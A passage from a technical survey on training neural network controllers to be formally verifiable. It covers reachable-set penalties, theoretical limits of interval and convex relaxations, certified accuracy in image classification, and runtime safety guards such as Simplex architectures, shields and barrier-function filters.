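The gradient passes back through the plant equations and every copy of the network, so training can reward feedback that shrinks the set over time. A penalty on a single pass through the network does not measure this shrinkage.

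A simpler controller is not always easier to verify. In Chaudhury and colleagues' main test, a unicycle with three state variables must pass two obstacles in 24 steps. They trained a neural network controller with three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons, and both its sampled trajectories and its computed boxes avoid the obstacles. They also trained an affine controller, a linear formula with eight adjustable numbers. Its sampled trajectories avoid the obstacles too, but its boxes hit one. An affine controller has no neurons to bound, so all the slack in its boxes must come from the plant's sines and cosines and from redrawing a box at each step. The more flexible network could learn a route on which this slack stays small.

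To isolate the effect of the volume penalty, Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers, one with a weight of 4 on the volume term and one with a weight of 0.05. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, but CROWN's boxes were much tighter with the heavier penalty. Of these studies, this comes closest to the two-neuron example, where the behaviour stays the same and only the proof changes. However, the evidence is a visual comparison of one pair of controllers. Chaudhury and colleagues do not report the volumes, a return or the variation between training runs, and they did not try a second verifier.

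Another run produced a guarantee with no time limit. With a penalty on late changes, the box at step 23 fitted inside the box at step 22, so once the vehicle is in the step 22 box, it can never leave. That box is about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal is a square with sides of 1, so the proof shows that the vehicle stays near the goal but not that it stays inside it.

The largest test uses a drone model with six state variables and a controller with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons. Its boxes avoid two obstacles over 20 steps, even though each starting position can vary by a full unit. The model is close to linear, with only weak drag and weak coupling between directions, so the result may not hold for a drone that has to tilt to move sideways. Chaudhury and colleagues compare training times only with an older method that estimates gradients numerically, so the overhead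 relative to ordinary training is unknown. On a standard two-variable oscillator, their method took 45 seconds and the older one took 188.

### Training for the worst-case return

Reachable-set losses need equations for the plant, which reinforcement learning often lacks. CAROL, the method of Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, learns a model of the plant along with the controller. "Abstract interpretation" is the general name for running a program on sets of values instead of single ones. Each round of training works as follows:

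1. Run the controller, record what happens, and fit a network that predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Simulate the controller in this model without measurement errors and record the return.
3. Repeat the simulation with intervals that cover every allowed measurement error, with extra width for errors in the model, and add up the lowest possible rewards.
4. Adjust the controller to raise its ordinary return and to keep the gap between the two returns below a limit.

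A multiplier on the gap acts as λ. It rises while the gap is over the limit and falls while it is under, so the designer chooses the permitted loss of return instead of the weight.

The paper gives a two-step example. From state s, a command a produces a next state and a reward that both equal s + a, and the controller sets a equal to the measured state. Starting from s = 1, the rewards are 2 and 4, for a return of 6. If each measurement can be off by up to 0.5, the first command lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the first reward and the next state both lie between 1.5 and 2.5. The second command then lies between 1 and 3, and the second reward between 2.5 and 5.5. The return is therefore at least 1.5 + 2.5 = 4, which leaves a gap of 2 from the error-free return.

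CAROL trains with plain intervals, which could have turned the controller off, as in the earlier example. Training over a single step avoids this problem. The true state is then one known point and only the measurement varies, so there is no link between state and command that the intervals could fail to capture.

The experiments use four MuJoCo robots and include the most complete return figures in this line of work. The table compares CAROL with the same learning algorithm without the penalty. The attack searches for the measurement errors that most change the controller's commands.

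| Robot | Normal return, ordinary training | Normal return, CAROL | Return under attack, ordinary training | Return under attack, CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,246 | 3,290 | 2,874 | 3,201 |
| Ant | 4,052 | 5,697 | 406 | 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,706 | 5,822 | 2,315 | 3,962 |
| Walker2d | 3,816 | 3,784 | 3,617 | 3,774 |

Without an attack, CAROL's return is almost the same as ordinary training's on Hopper and Walker2d. It is about a quarter lower on HalfCheetah, which also lost the most with lookup tables. The size of that loss is uncertain because CAROL's score varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 2,402. CAROL's return is about 40 per cent higher on Ant, but the baseline was probably weak, since another method, SA-PPO, scored 5,369 there. Under attack, CAROL does better than ordinary training on all four robots. Each training step takes about twice as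 long with CAROL.

The certificates are much weaker than the returns suggest. Yang and colleagues trained CAROL against measurement errors of 0.05 or 0.075, but their main certificates cover errors of only 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, but the bounds were already poor at ten steps on Ant and at twenty on HalfCheetah. The allowance for error in the learned model holds with a probability of 90 per cent at each step, so the guaranteed chance that it holds for ten steps in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The paper's theorem subtracts a correction for the remaining cases, but the plotted bounds leave it out. CAROL does certify higher worst-case returns than the other methods in the study. Its results are good evidence that training with bounds can make a walking robot resist measurement errors, but they are far from proving that the robot will walk safely for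 a whole episode.

### Bounds fast enough to train against

Training calls the reachability tool at every iteration. The unicycle controller, a small network, trained for 20,000 iterations of 24 steps each, which required 480,000 CROWN calculations. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics and Controllers* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that runs many such calculations at once on a graphics processor.

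Graphics processors work best on arrays of fixed size, but the polynomial in an ordinary Taylor model can have very many terms. DiffReach keeps a constant, the linear terms and at most the products of those terms with time, and puts everything else into the interval remainder. It also makes CROWN use the same slope for its upper and lower lines. The network's output then has the same form as the plant's Taylor model, so the tool doesn't need to convert either one into a box, which would lose the link between state and command.

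The controllers learn to imitate recorded commands, with an added penalty of λ·log(1 + V), where V is the sum of the set's widths over all variables and steps. The logarithm keeps an occasional very large set from dominating the gradient. Training starts with a horizon of one step and gradually lengthens it, because an untrained network can produce sets too large to give a useful gradient.

Shen and Chou tested controllers and learned plant models on two tasks, flying a quadrotor and pushing a T-shaped block. Across 1,000 random starting sets, training with the penalty gave substantially tighter reachable sets with what they call "only slight degradation" in ordinary performance. They plot this loss but give no number for it.

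Tight sets over the training horizon did not guarantee tight sets beyond it. At the usual horizon, the set computed for the quadrotor controller typically had 1.9 times the volume of a sampled set. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42 per cent of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw into eight pieces in total lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24 per cent.

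DiffReach also computed reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The sets covered two seconds of flight in 100 steps and were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as sets estimated from 100,000 samples. The calculation took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor. The six-quadrotor system has many more state variables than any competition problem, but this tested only the analysis, not training a controller for the swarm.

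A penalty on a learned plant model needs more caution than a penalty on a controller, because changing the model, unlike changing the controller, doesn't affect how the real system moves. A model that learns to predict a narrow spread could therefore understate how far the real block or drone will stray. Shen and Chou note that their guarantees apply to the learned model, and suggest adding measured error bounds to the sets.

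### Fitting one verifier's bounds

Training a controller against one tool's bounds might make it easier to verify with that tool but not with others. The unicycle controllers can't show whether this happens, because they were both trained and checked with CROWN. CAROL provides slightly better evidence, since it trains with interval bounds and certifies with the tighter CROWN bounds.

The navigation controllers are the best test so far. Set training with zonotopes helped every tool that was run on both controllers, including CROWN-Reach, which does not use zonotopes, so most of the benefit isn't specific to one tool. The speed-up was much larger for CORA, whose software the training method also uses, than for CROWN-Reach. This may be partly because the training fits the controller to CORA's approximations, and partly because the tools split the starting set differently.

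Training could also exploit a mistake in the verifier. If a bug made the computed set too small for certain weights, gradient descent on the size of that set would tend to move towards those weights. Proving the final result with a separately coded tool would guard against this better than rerunning the tool used in training.

### Safer behaviour without an easier proof

Training can also make a controller more robust without making it easier to verify. Wendl and colleagues compared their method with adversarial training, which looks for a single harmful measurement error at each step and trains the controller to withstand it. Adversarially trained controllers did better than ordinary ones against the attack used in training, but their guaranteed returns were no better on any of the tasks. Adversarial training doesn't measure how loosely a verification tool will bound the other points in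 the box, so it can make the attack less effective without narrowing the set the tool computes.

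## Are there proven limits on what an easily verified network can compute?

Training can find a controller with tight bounds only if one exists. A large enough ReLU network can compute any continuous piecewise-linear function, but a given relaxation may still bound that network loosely. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, call a relaxation *precise* for a network if it returns the output's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

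Precision depends on how the network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Both of these formulas rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat elsewhere:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the subtraction and the exact range, [0, 1], for the nested formula. The nested formula's inner ReLU cuts off values below 0, and its outer ReLU cuts off values above 1.

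### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of f's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region.

The proof cuts the range of f into thin horizontal slices. For each slice, a small subnetwork outputs 0 where f is below the slice and 1 where f is above it, and the full network adds up these outputs, scaled by the thickness of a slice. On a given box, most of the subnetworks are constantly 0, constantly 1, or take both values, and interval bounds are exact for all of these. The bounds can be loose only for the few slices near f's minimum and maximum on the box, which add little error because each slice is thin.

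Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) extended the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*. So in principle, a network can approximate any continuous controller as closely as desired and still be verifiable with even the crudest relaxation.

Finding the network is difficult. These constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input region, and Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient general method can replace them. With a fast way to convert any network into an interval-friendly copy, a single interval calculation on the copy would give the original's output range. But estimating that range is harder than any NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption about complexity classes. For outputs between 0 and 1, this holds for every tolerance below 1/2. At 1/2 the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is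 always a close enough answer. A designer who trains a controller from scratch doesn't have to convert arbitrary networks, so particular tasks may still be easy.

### Three points that defeat interval arithmetic

Coming arbitrarily close is weaker than being exact. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider a one-input network whose output must be negative for every input less than 1 away from −2 or 2, and positive for every input less than 1 away from 0. The function 1 − |x| meets these requirements.

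Any continuous function that meets the requirement equals zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, its interval bounds on some interval strictly between those points include that value. Here that value is zero, so on some interval inside (−1, 1) the tool can't prove that the output is positive. This is true of ReLU networks of any size or shape.

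The obvious network, 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has interval bounds of [1 − 2r, 1] on [−r, r], so interval analysis can prove that its output is positive only for r below 1/2. By the approximation theorem, some deeper network works for a radius of 0.99 and another for 0.999. However, no single network works for every radius below 1.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose neighboring points are 2 apart and the network's output must alternate between 1 and −1 from one point to the next. Interval analysis can't prove that the output keeps the correct sign within a distance α of every point if there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. For α = 1/2, the proof is impossible with nine or more points.

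### The maximum of two numbers

Tighter relaxations are precise for more functions. The *triangle* relaxation, the tightest convex relaxation of a single neuron considered alone, bounds an undecided ReLU above by CROWN's upper line and below by both 0 and z. The table covers continuous piecewise-linear functions and shows whether a designer can always find a network for which a given relaxation is precise. "Open" marks questions that Baader and colleagues did not settle.

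| Relaxation | One variable, always rising or always falling | One variable, convex | One variable, any shape | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| CROWN, lower slope fixed at 0 or at 1 | yes | yes | open | no |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open | no |
| All neurons in a layer jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A controller that brakes as hard as the more urgent of two hazards requires has to compute max(x, y). This takes only one neuron:

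max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the neuron's input z = x − y ranges from −1 to 1 and its upper line is (z + 1)/2. So the best upper bound is

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, although the true maximum is 1. At that corner z is 0 and the neuron outputs 0, but the line allows 1/2. The line has to be that high to make room for z = 1, which can only happen when y = 0. A relaxation that describes the neuron by z alone can't make use of this fact.

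Using a different ReLU network to compute max(x, y) doesn't help. For any such network, Baader and colleagues consider a square around a point where x = y, small enough that each neuron either never switches inside it or switches exactly on the diagonal. They prove that the network's triangle bounds on this square are no tighter than those of the one-neuron formula, which are too high by half the square's width. Since max(x, y) is convex and never falls when an input rises, no single-neuron relaxation can be precise for all functions of two or more variables with these properties. This is surprising because the exact range of such a function over a box is given by its values at two corners.

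### Treating a whole layer at once

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study relaxations that bound the neurons in a layer jointly. For max(x, y), such a relaxation keeps track of y as well as x − y, and so can add the constraint

ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y.

This holds because neither x − y nor 0 can exceed 1 − y. Adding y to both sides of max(x − y, 0) ≤ 1 − y gives the exact bound max(x, y) ≤ 1. Repeating this step bounds the maximum of any number of inputs.

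But Mao and colleagues also prove that no such relaxation is exact for every network. In their example, two neurons map a square of inputs to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two spikes that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The following layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this set. A convex relaxation must also include the points between the spikes, such as (1, 1), where the formula gives 0, so the tool's lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights increases this error by the same factor.

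Bounding several layers jointly doesn't remove the problem. If a relaxation covers any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, inserting enough layers that copy their input will separate the two halves of the example. The theorem also covers sigmoid and tanh networks, and the proofs are formalised in the proof checker Lean.

Splitting the input region into pieces restores exactness. A whole-layer relaxation is exact on any piece that stays convex through every layer. In the worst case it needs no more pieces than a single-neuron relaxation, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer, but bounding each piece takes more computation.

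Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any continuous piecewise-linear function on a given region, some network has exact whole-layer bounds. This result has limited use because the network clips its output to the function's true range, which its builder must already know. The theorem also guarantees exact bounds only for the region as a whole, not for smaller boxes inside it. Interval bounds can also be exact over the whole region. For example, on the unit square, the interval bounds on y + ReLU(x − y) are [0, 2], and clipping the output with the nested formula from the start of this section tightens them to the exact range, [0, 1].

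### Exact bounds in computer arithmetic

The impossibility results assume real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves the opposite for the rounded numbers that computers use. For any target function, even a discontinuous one, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds exactly match the range of the rounded function on every box of inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1.

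The three-point argument fails here because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. A network's output can change from positive to negative between two neighbouring numbers without ever being zero. The theorem holds even for networks with no activation function, because rounding errors make their sums nonlinear.

This is also an existence proof. The common 32-bit format has about two billion numbers between −1 and 1, so a function of two such numbers has more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs. A network that matches an arbitrary function at all of them would be far too large to build.

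### How much precision a controller needs

Verifying a controller takes bounds tight enough to stay within the requirement's margin on the sets that come up in the proof, not exact bounds on every box. Suppose max(x, y) must stay below 1.2 on the unit square. The triangle bound is 1.5, which is too high. Halving both input ranges lowers it to 1.25, and halving them again lowers it to 1.125, which is enough. Splitting on the neuron instead makes the bound exact after one cut, since the output is x on one side of the diagonal and y on the other. A theorem about exactness describes a limit on what a tool can prove in a single pass, and splitting gets around that limit but takes more time.

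Exact bounds on the network aren't enough for a closed-loop proof either. Intervals bound the command of the earlier two-neuron controller exactly, but the enclosure of its closed loop still grew at every step. The looseness came from the plant equation, which these theorems don't cover.

### The measured gap in image classification

The best measurements of how much capability networks lose when they are made verifiable come from image classification. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a verifier proves that the label stays correct under any change of at most ε to each pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 2/255 allows each value to change by up to two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

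Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained networks to be certifiable using a "teacher" network of the same size that had been trained only against attacks. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet). "Attacked" means accuracy under a strong standard attack.

| Data and ε | Teacher: standard | Teacher: attacked | Certifiable network: standard | Certifiable network: attacked | Certifiable network: certified |
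|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On digits, the verifiable network loses almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, its standard accuracy is 20 points lower than the teacher's, but its worst-case accuracy is only about 6 points lower, if we compare its certified score with the teacher's score under attack. The teachers themselves are very hard to certify. Within 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not certify any of the teachers on any of the first ten images. That is a small sample, though, and De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, certified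 a similar teacher on 17 per cent of 500 TinyImageNet images.

Other methods strike a different balance between standard and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, De Palma's method reaches 81.6 per cent standard and 64.4 per cent certified accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255. At 8/255, SortNet, a network whose design keeps its Lipschitz constant at 1, beats every ReLU network, with 54.8 per cent standard and 40.4 per cent certified accuracy. De Palma's method certifies only 14 per cent of ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, even at a radius of 1/255.

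Small differences in results are weak evidence that one method is better than another. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports that the advantage of newer methods shrinks considerably once the older ones are properly tuned. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method over the whole trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. They found better settings for almost all of the methods, but little progress at 8/255 since the earliest interval training. They also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. Tuning on separate images made every trade-off worse, so published figures are probably somewhat too high.

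### Why tighter bounds have trained worse networks

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that training with plain intervals often gives higher certified accuracy than training with zonotopes or CROWN. This is surprising because zonotopes and CROWN are tighter relaxations, which should give a better training signal by penalising the network less for errors introduced by the verification tool.

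This is because tighter bounds can be harder to optimise. Many versions of CROWN use a slope of 0 or 1 for each neuron's lower bounding line, depending on which side of zero its input range extends further. For a neuron whose input z ranges from −1 to u, the line is 0 while u is just below 1. When u passes 1, the line becomes z, and the neuron's lower bound drops at once from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make the loss jump, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds are looser, but they change continuously with the weights.

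*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation, since tight relaxations became usable for training once the loss was smoother. Most of the leading methods take another route and mix two losses,

(1 − α) × (loss under an attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds).

An attack underestimates the worst case and intervals overestimate it, so the mixture falls between the two. The mixture isn't a sound bound, but the final verification doesn't rely on it. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

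### What causes the gap, and whether controllers share it

The impossibility theorem of Mirman and colleagues is probably not the main explanation for the low accuracy of certified classifiers, although they offer it as one. The theorem requires a proof for every radius up to half the distance between differently labelled examples, whereas the benchmarks fix one radius. The final check also uses branch and bound, so the limits of a single pass don't apply to it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy is within a percentage point of accuracy under attack, so at most 1% of the test images can be robust without being certified.

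Robustness itself accounts for some of the lost accuracy. Hwang and colleagues report that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers exceed 99 per cent, far above the teachers in the table, though those classifiers are also much larger. The further drop from teacher to certifiable network comes from training for verifiability. Better tuning, smoother loss functions and the use of teachers have all reduced this drop, so at least part of it is a failure of optimisation. The kind of network may matter as well. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255, where SortNet does better, but no theorem establishes such limits. Accurate, interval-friendly networks may also exist but be too large to train.

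These numbers may not carry over to controllers with a few state variables. Halving the range of every input once gives 16 boxes for a cart and pole, which has four state variables, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. A verifier can therefore tighten much of a small controller's loose bounds by splitting the input ranges, while an image classifier has to be trained to have tight bounds. A classifier must also switch labels somewhere, and every image too close to that boundary counts as a failure, while a controller's command can often change gradually.

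Closed loops add another difficulty because errors compound from one control step to the next. The usual recipe for images may also work poorly for them, since training on an interval bound alone turned the controller off in the earlier one-variable example.

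## Can a small verified part guard a large unverified one?

A designer can also leave the learned controller unchanged and prove nothing about it. The controller then only proposes actions, and a small verified component, the guard, accepts, corrects or replaces each one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as capable as its designers can make it, but it controls the machine only while the guard's conditions hold.

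*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a much faster one. The system runs the fast program, stops it from adding, changing or deleting items, and checks that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead. The output is always correct, however bad the fast program is, and the slow program determines the worst-case speed.

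Control is harder to guard than sorting because usually nobody can check that a steering command is right. The guard can check a weaker condition, that the system could still be kept safe after carrying out the command.

### Switching to a verified backup

The *Simplex architecture*, which Sha and colleagues developed, has a capable controller, a verified backup controller and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the backup, starting from that state, keeps the system safe and in recoverable states from then on. The decision module can act only once per time step, so it needs a safety margin. A common method shrinks the set of recoverable states by the maximum distance the state can move in one step, and hands control to the backup as soon as the state leaves the smaller set.

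A system can become unrecoverable before it fails. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time.

The unverified controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

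In practice, confidence in the backup may come more from experience than from formal proof. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise. The 747's laws had been in use for over 25 years, which is strong evidence, though not proof, that they work.

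In the traditional design, the backup stays in control once it has taken over, so the capable controller is never used again after one false alarm. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to retrain the neural controller after it triggers a handover and to switch back to it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the system checks the backup's behaviour as it runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance and can also be a neural network. In the paper's simulations, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

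### What a weaker backup costs

Consider a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v. The handover takes τ seconds, and an engineer has proven that the backup can brake at b or harder. The car must hand over no later than

vτ + v²/(2b)

from the obstacle. At 20 m/s with a delay of 0.1 seconds, a backup proven to brake at 5 m/s² needs 2 + 40 = 42 metres. If the engineer can prove only 4 m/s², it needs 2 + 50 = 52 metres.

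The brakes may be identical in both cases. The capable controller loses the ten metres because the guarantee is weaker, even if it could have used them safely. Equivalently, a car 42 metres from the obstacle may travel at 20 m/s under the stronger guarantee but only 17.9 m/s under the weaker one. A controller that would have braked at 80 metres anyway loses nothing.

Both distances are based on a constant speed during the delay. If the capable controller might be accelerating at 3 m/s² when the handover begins, the stronger backup needs 43.2 metres. The guard has to allow for this unless it also limits acceleration.

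### Shields for discrete choices

If the controller chooses from a short list of actions, software can compute the guard. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls this guard a *shield*. The engineer supplies a safety requirement and a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. The software treats the problem as a game in which the environment makes a move, the controller responds, and the controller loses if an unsafe state ever occurs. It finds every state from which the environment can force a loss, however many moves later. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to avoid those states.

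One example of a shield protects a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve adds one to two litres per second, users draw off up to one litre per second, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening above a level of 93. The software built the shield in under a second from a game with only 602 states. The learner's task was to save energy, but the shield's model omits energy because it has to cover only what matters for safety.

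Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the model. If users of the real tank always drew at least half a litre per second, opening the valve at a level of 94 would be safe, since the level could reach only 98.5 in three seconds. The shield would still block it because, in the model, there may be moments when nobody is using water.

Shielding caused little loss of performance in these experiments. In the video game Seaquest, shielding left the learner's performance unchanged while preventing every violation of two rules about when to surface. In a driving simulation, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

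### The smallest safe correction

For commands that vary continuously, the guard can correct a proposal instead of rejecting it. A barrier-function filter takes the proposed command u₀ and solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² over u, subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where h is a barrier function for the plant. A proposal that meets the condition passes through unchanged. Otherwise the filter picks the closest command that does. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that if the plant equations are linear in the command, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

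For the braking car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and u the commanded acceleration. With proven braking of 5 m/s², a suitable barrier function is

h = d − v²/10,

the distance that would remain after a full stop. It changes at the rate −v − vu/5, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 5αh/v − 5.

Suppose α is 1 per second and the controller proposes to hold 20 m/s. At 60 metres, h is 20 and the acceleration limit is zero, so the filter just allows the proposal. If the car were still doing 20 m/s at 50 metres, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it would have to brake at the full 5 m/s². The filter starts braking earlier than the Simplex switch does, but it starts gently.

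The designer chooses how early the filter intervenes by setting α. For a car commanded to hold 20 m/s, the filter first intervenes at 40 + 20/α metres, so raising α from 1 to 10 moves that point from 60 metres to 42. A larger α gives the controller more freedom but leaves less room for delay and modelling error, which the formula ignores. For this car, the filter's problem always has a solution while h is at least zero, because full braking satisfies the condition, but with other plants the filter may have no permitted command.

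Finding h is usually the hard part, and an unverified learned barrier function provides no safety guarantee. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) tested one as a filter on a simulated wheeled robot, and only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

### How interventions affect return

Krasowski and colleagues compared three kinds of guard on a pendulum and on a drone that flies in a vertical plane. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, such as one picked at random. *Projection* picks the closest safe action, as a barrier-function filter does. *Masking* lets the learner choose only among safe actions. They trained five learning algorithms ten times each. All the guards prevented every violation, while the unguarded learners still had some after training converged.

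On the drone, replacement achieved a higher average return than projection or masking and intervened much less often. Fewer interventions were generally associated with higher return. Subtracting a small penalty from the reward at each intervention gave the best results, raising the average return above that of the unguarded learners.

The smallest correction did worse than a random safe action. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, trace the difficulty to action aliasing, in which different proposals are corrected to the same action. Suppose the filter limits acceleration to at most −2.5 m/s². Proposals of −2, 0 and 3 all become −2.5 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal about which was closest to the limit. Adding a penalty equal to the squared size of the correction distinguishes them, with penalties of 0.25,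 6.25 and 30.25. Krasowski and colleagues noted another problem with projection. It leaves the system at the edge of the safe set, where few safe actions remain for the next step.

Penalties don't always help. In a navigation task where the shortest route runs close to obstacles, Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties slightly lowered the return of one of their two algorithms. They also built the filter into the controller so that training could follow gradients through it. With suitable penalties, this matched or beat the simpler arrangement for deterministic controllers, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computation.

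A guard's effect on performance also depends on when the designer adds it. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that agents trained with a shield outperform agents that receive it only after training, because an agent trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. In continuous control this can cause chattering, where the controller repeatedly moves towards an unsafe action and the shield repeatedly corrects it.

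### When a guard costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not reduce return. Such a filter intervenes only when an action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever.

The filter never changes an action of the best safe controller, so that controller earns its full return with the filter in place. Any other controller becomes safe once filtered, so it can't earn more than the best safe controller. Training to the optimum with the filter on therefore yields the best return any safe controller can achieve.

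Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or circle a track inside walls. Before each action, their filter simulated whether the car could still come to a safe stop afterwards. The car committed no violations in five training runs on each task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of unguarded training. Another filter, which needed less computation because it relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, did not prevent every violation.

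The theorem compares the result with the best *safe* controller, so it doesn't count the return lost to the safety requirement. It also requires the perfect filter. Oh and colleagues say that the standard way of computing one doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and their tasks supply more than 40 measurements, so they approximated it. Their filter also used a simulator to make predictions, while a filter on a real car would depend on how well its model matches the road.

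### A verified tracker under a generative planner

The main method of Nath and colleagues places the verified part underneath the large network instead of beside it. The large network is a generative motion planner, which turns a start, a goal and sometimes a picture or an instruction into a path. Such planners often have millions of neurons, far more than verification tools can handle. When Nath and colleagues tried to bound a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew without limit, although the real trajectories did not.

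They therefore verify only a small tracking controller, usually with two hidden layers of eight neurons, that steers the robot along a given path:

1. Sample a path from the planner and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Hold the path fixed and use a CROWN-based tool to bound every state the tracked robot can reach over 100 control steps.
3. Store the path in a library if these sets avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal.
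4. At run time, ask the planner for a new path and follow the most similar one in the library.

Each proof covers all starting states in a small box and all disturbances within a stated bound. For the planar drone, the box extends 15 centimetres either way in each position coordinate, with speed and tilt known exactly. The time horizon is five seconds. The table gives the share of runs that stayed safe.

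| Planner | Paths sampled | Planner's path, no tracking | Planner's path, tracked | Verified library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, planar drone | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100%, proven |
| Flow-matching model, planar drone | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100%, proven |
| Vision-language model, wheeled robot | 50 | – | 16% | 100%, proven |

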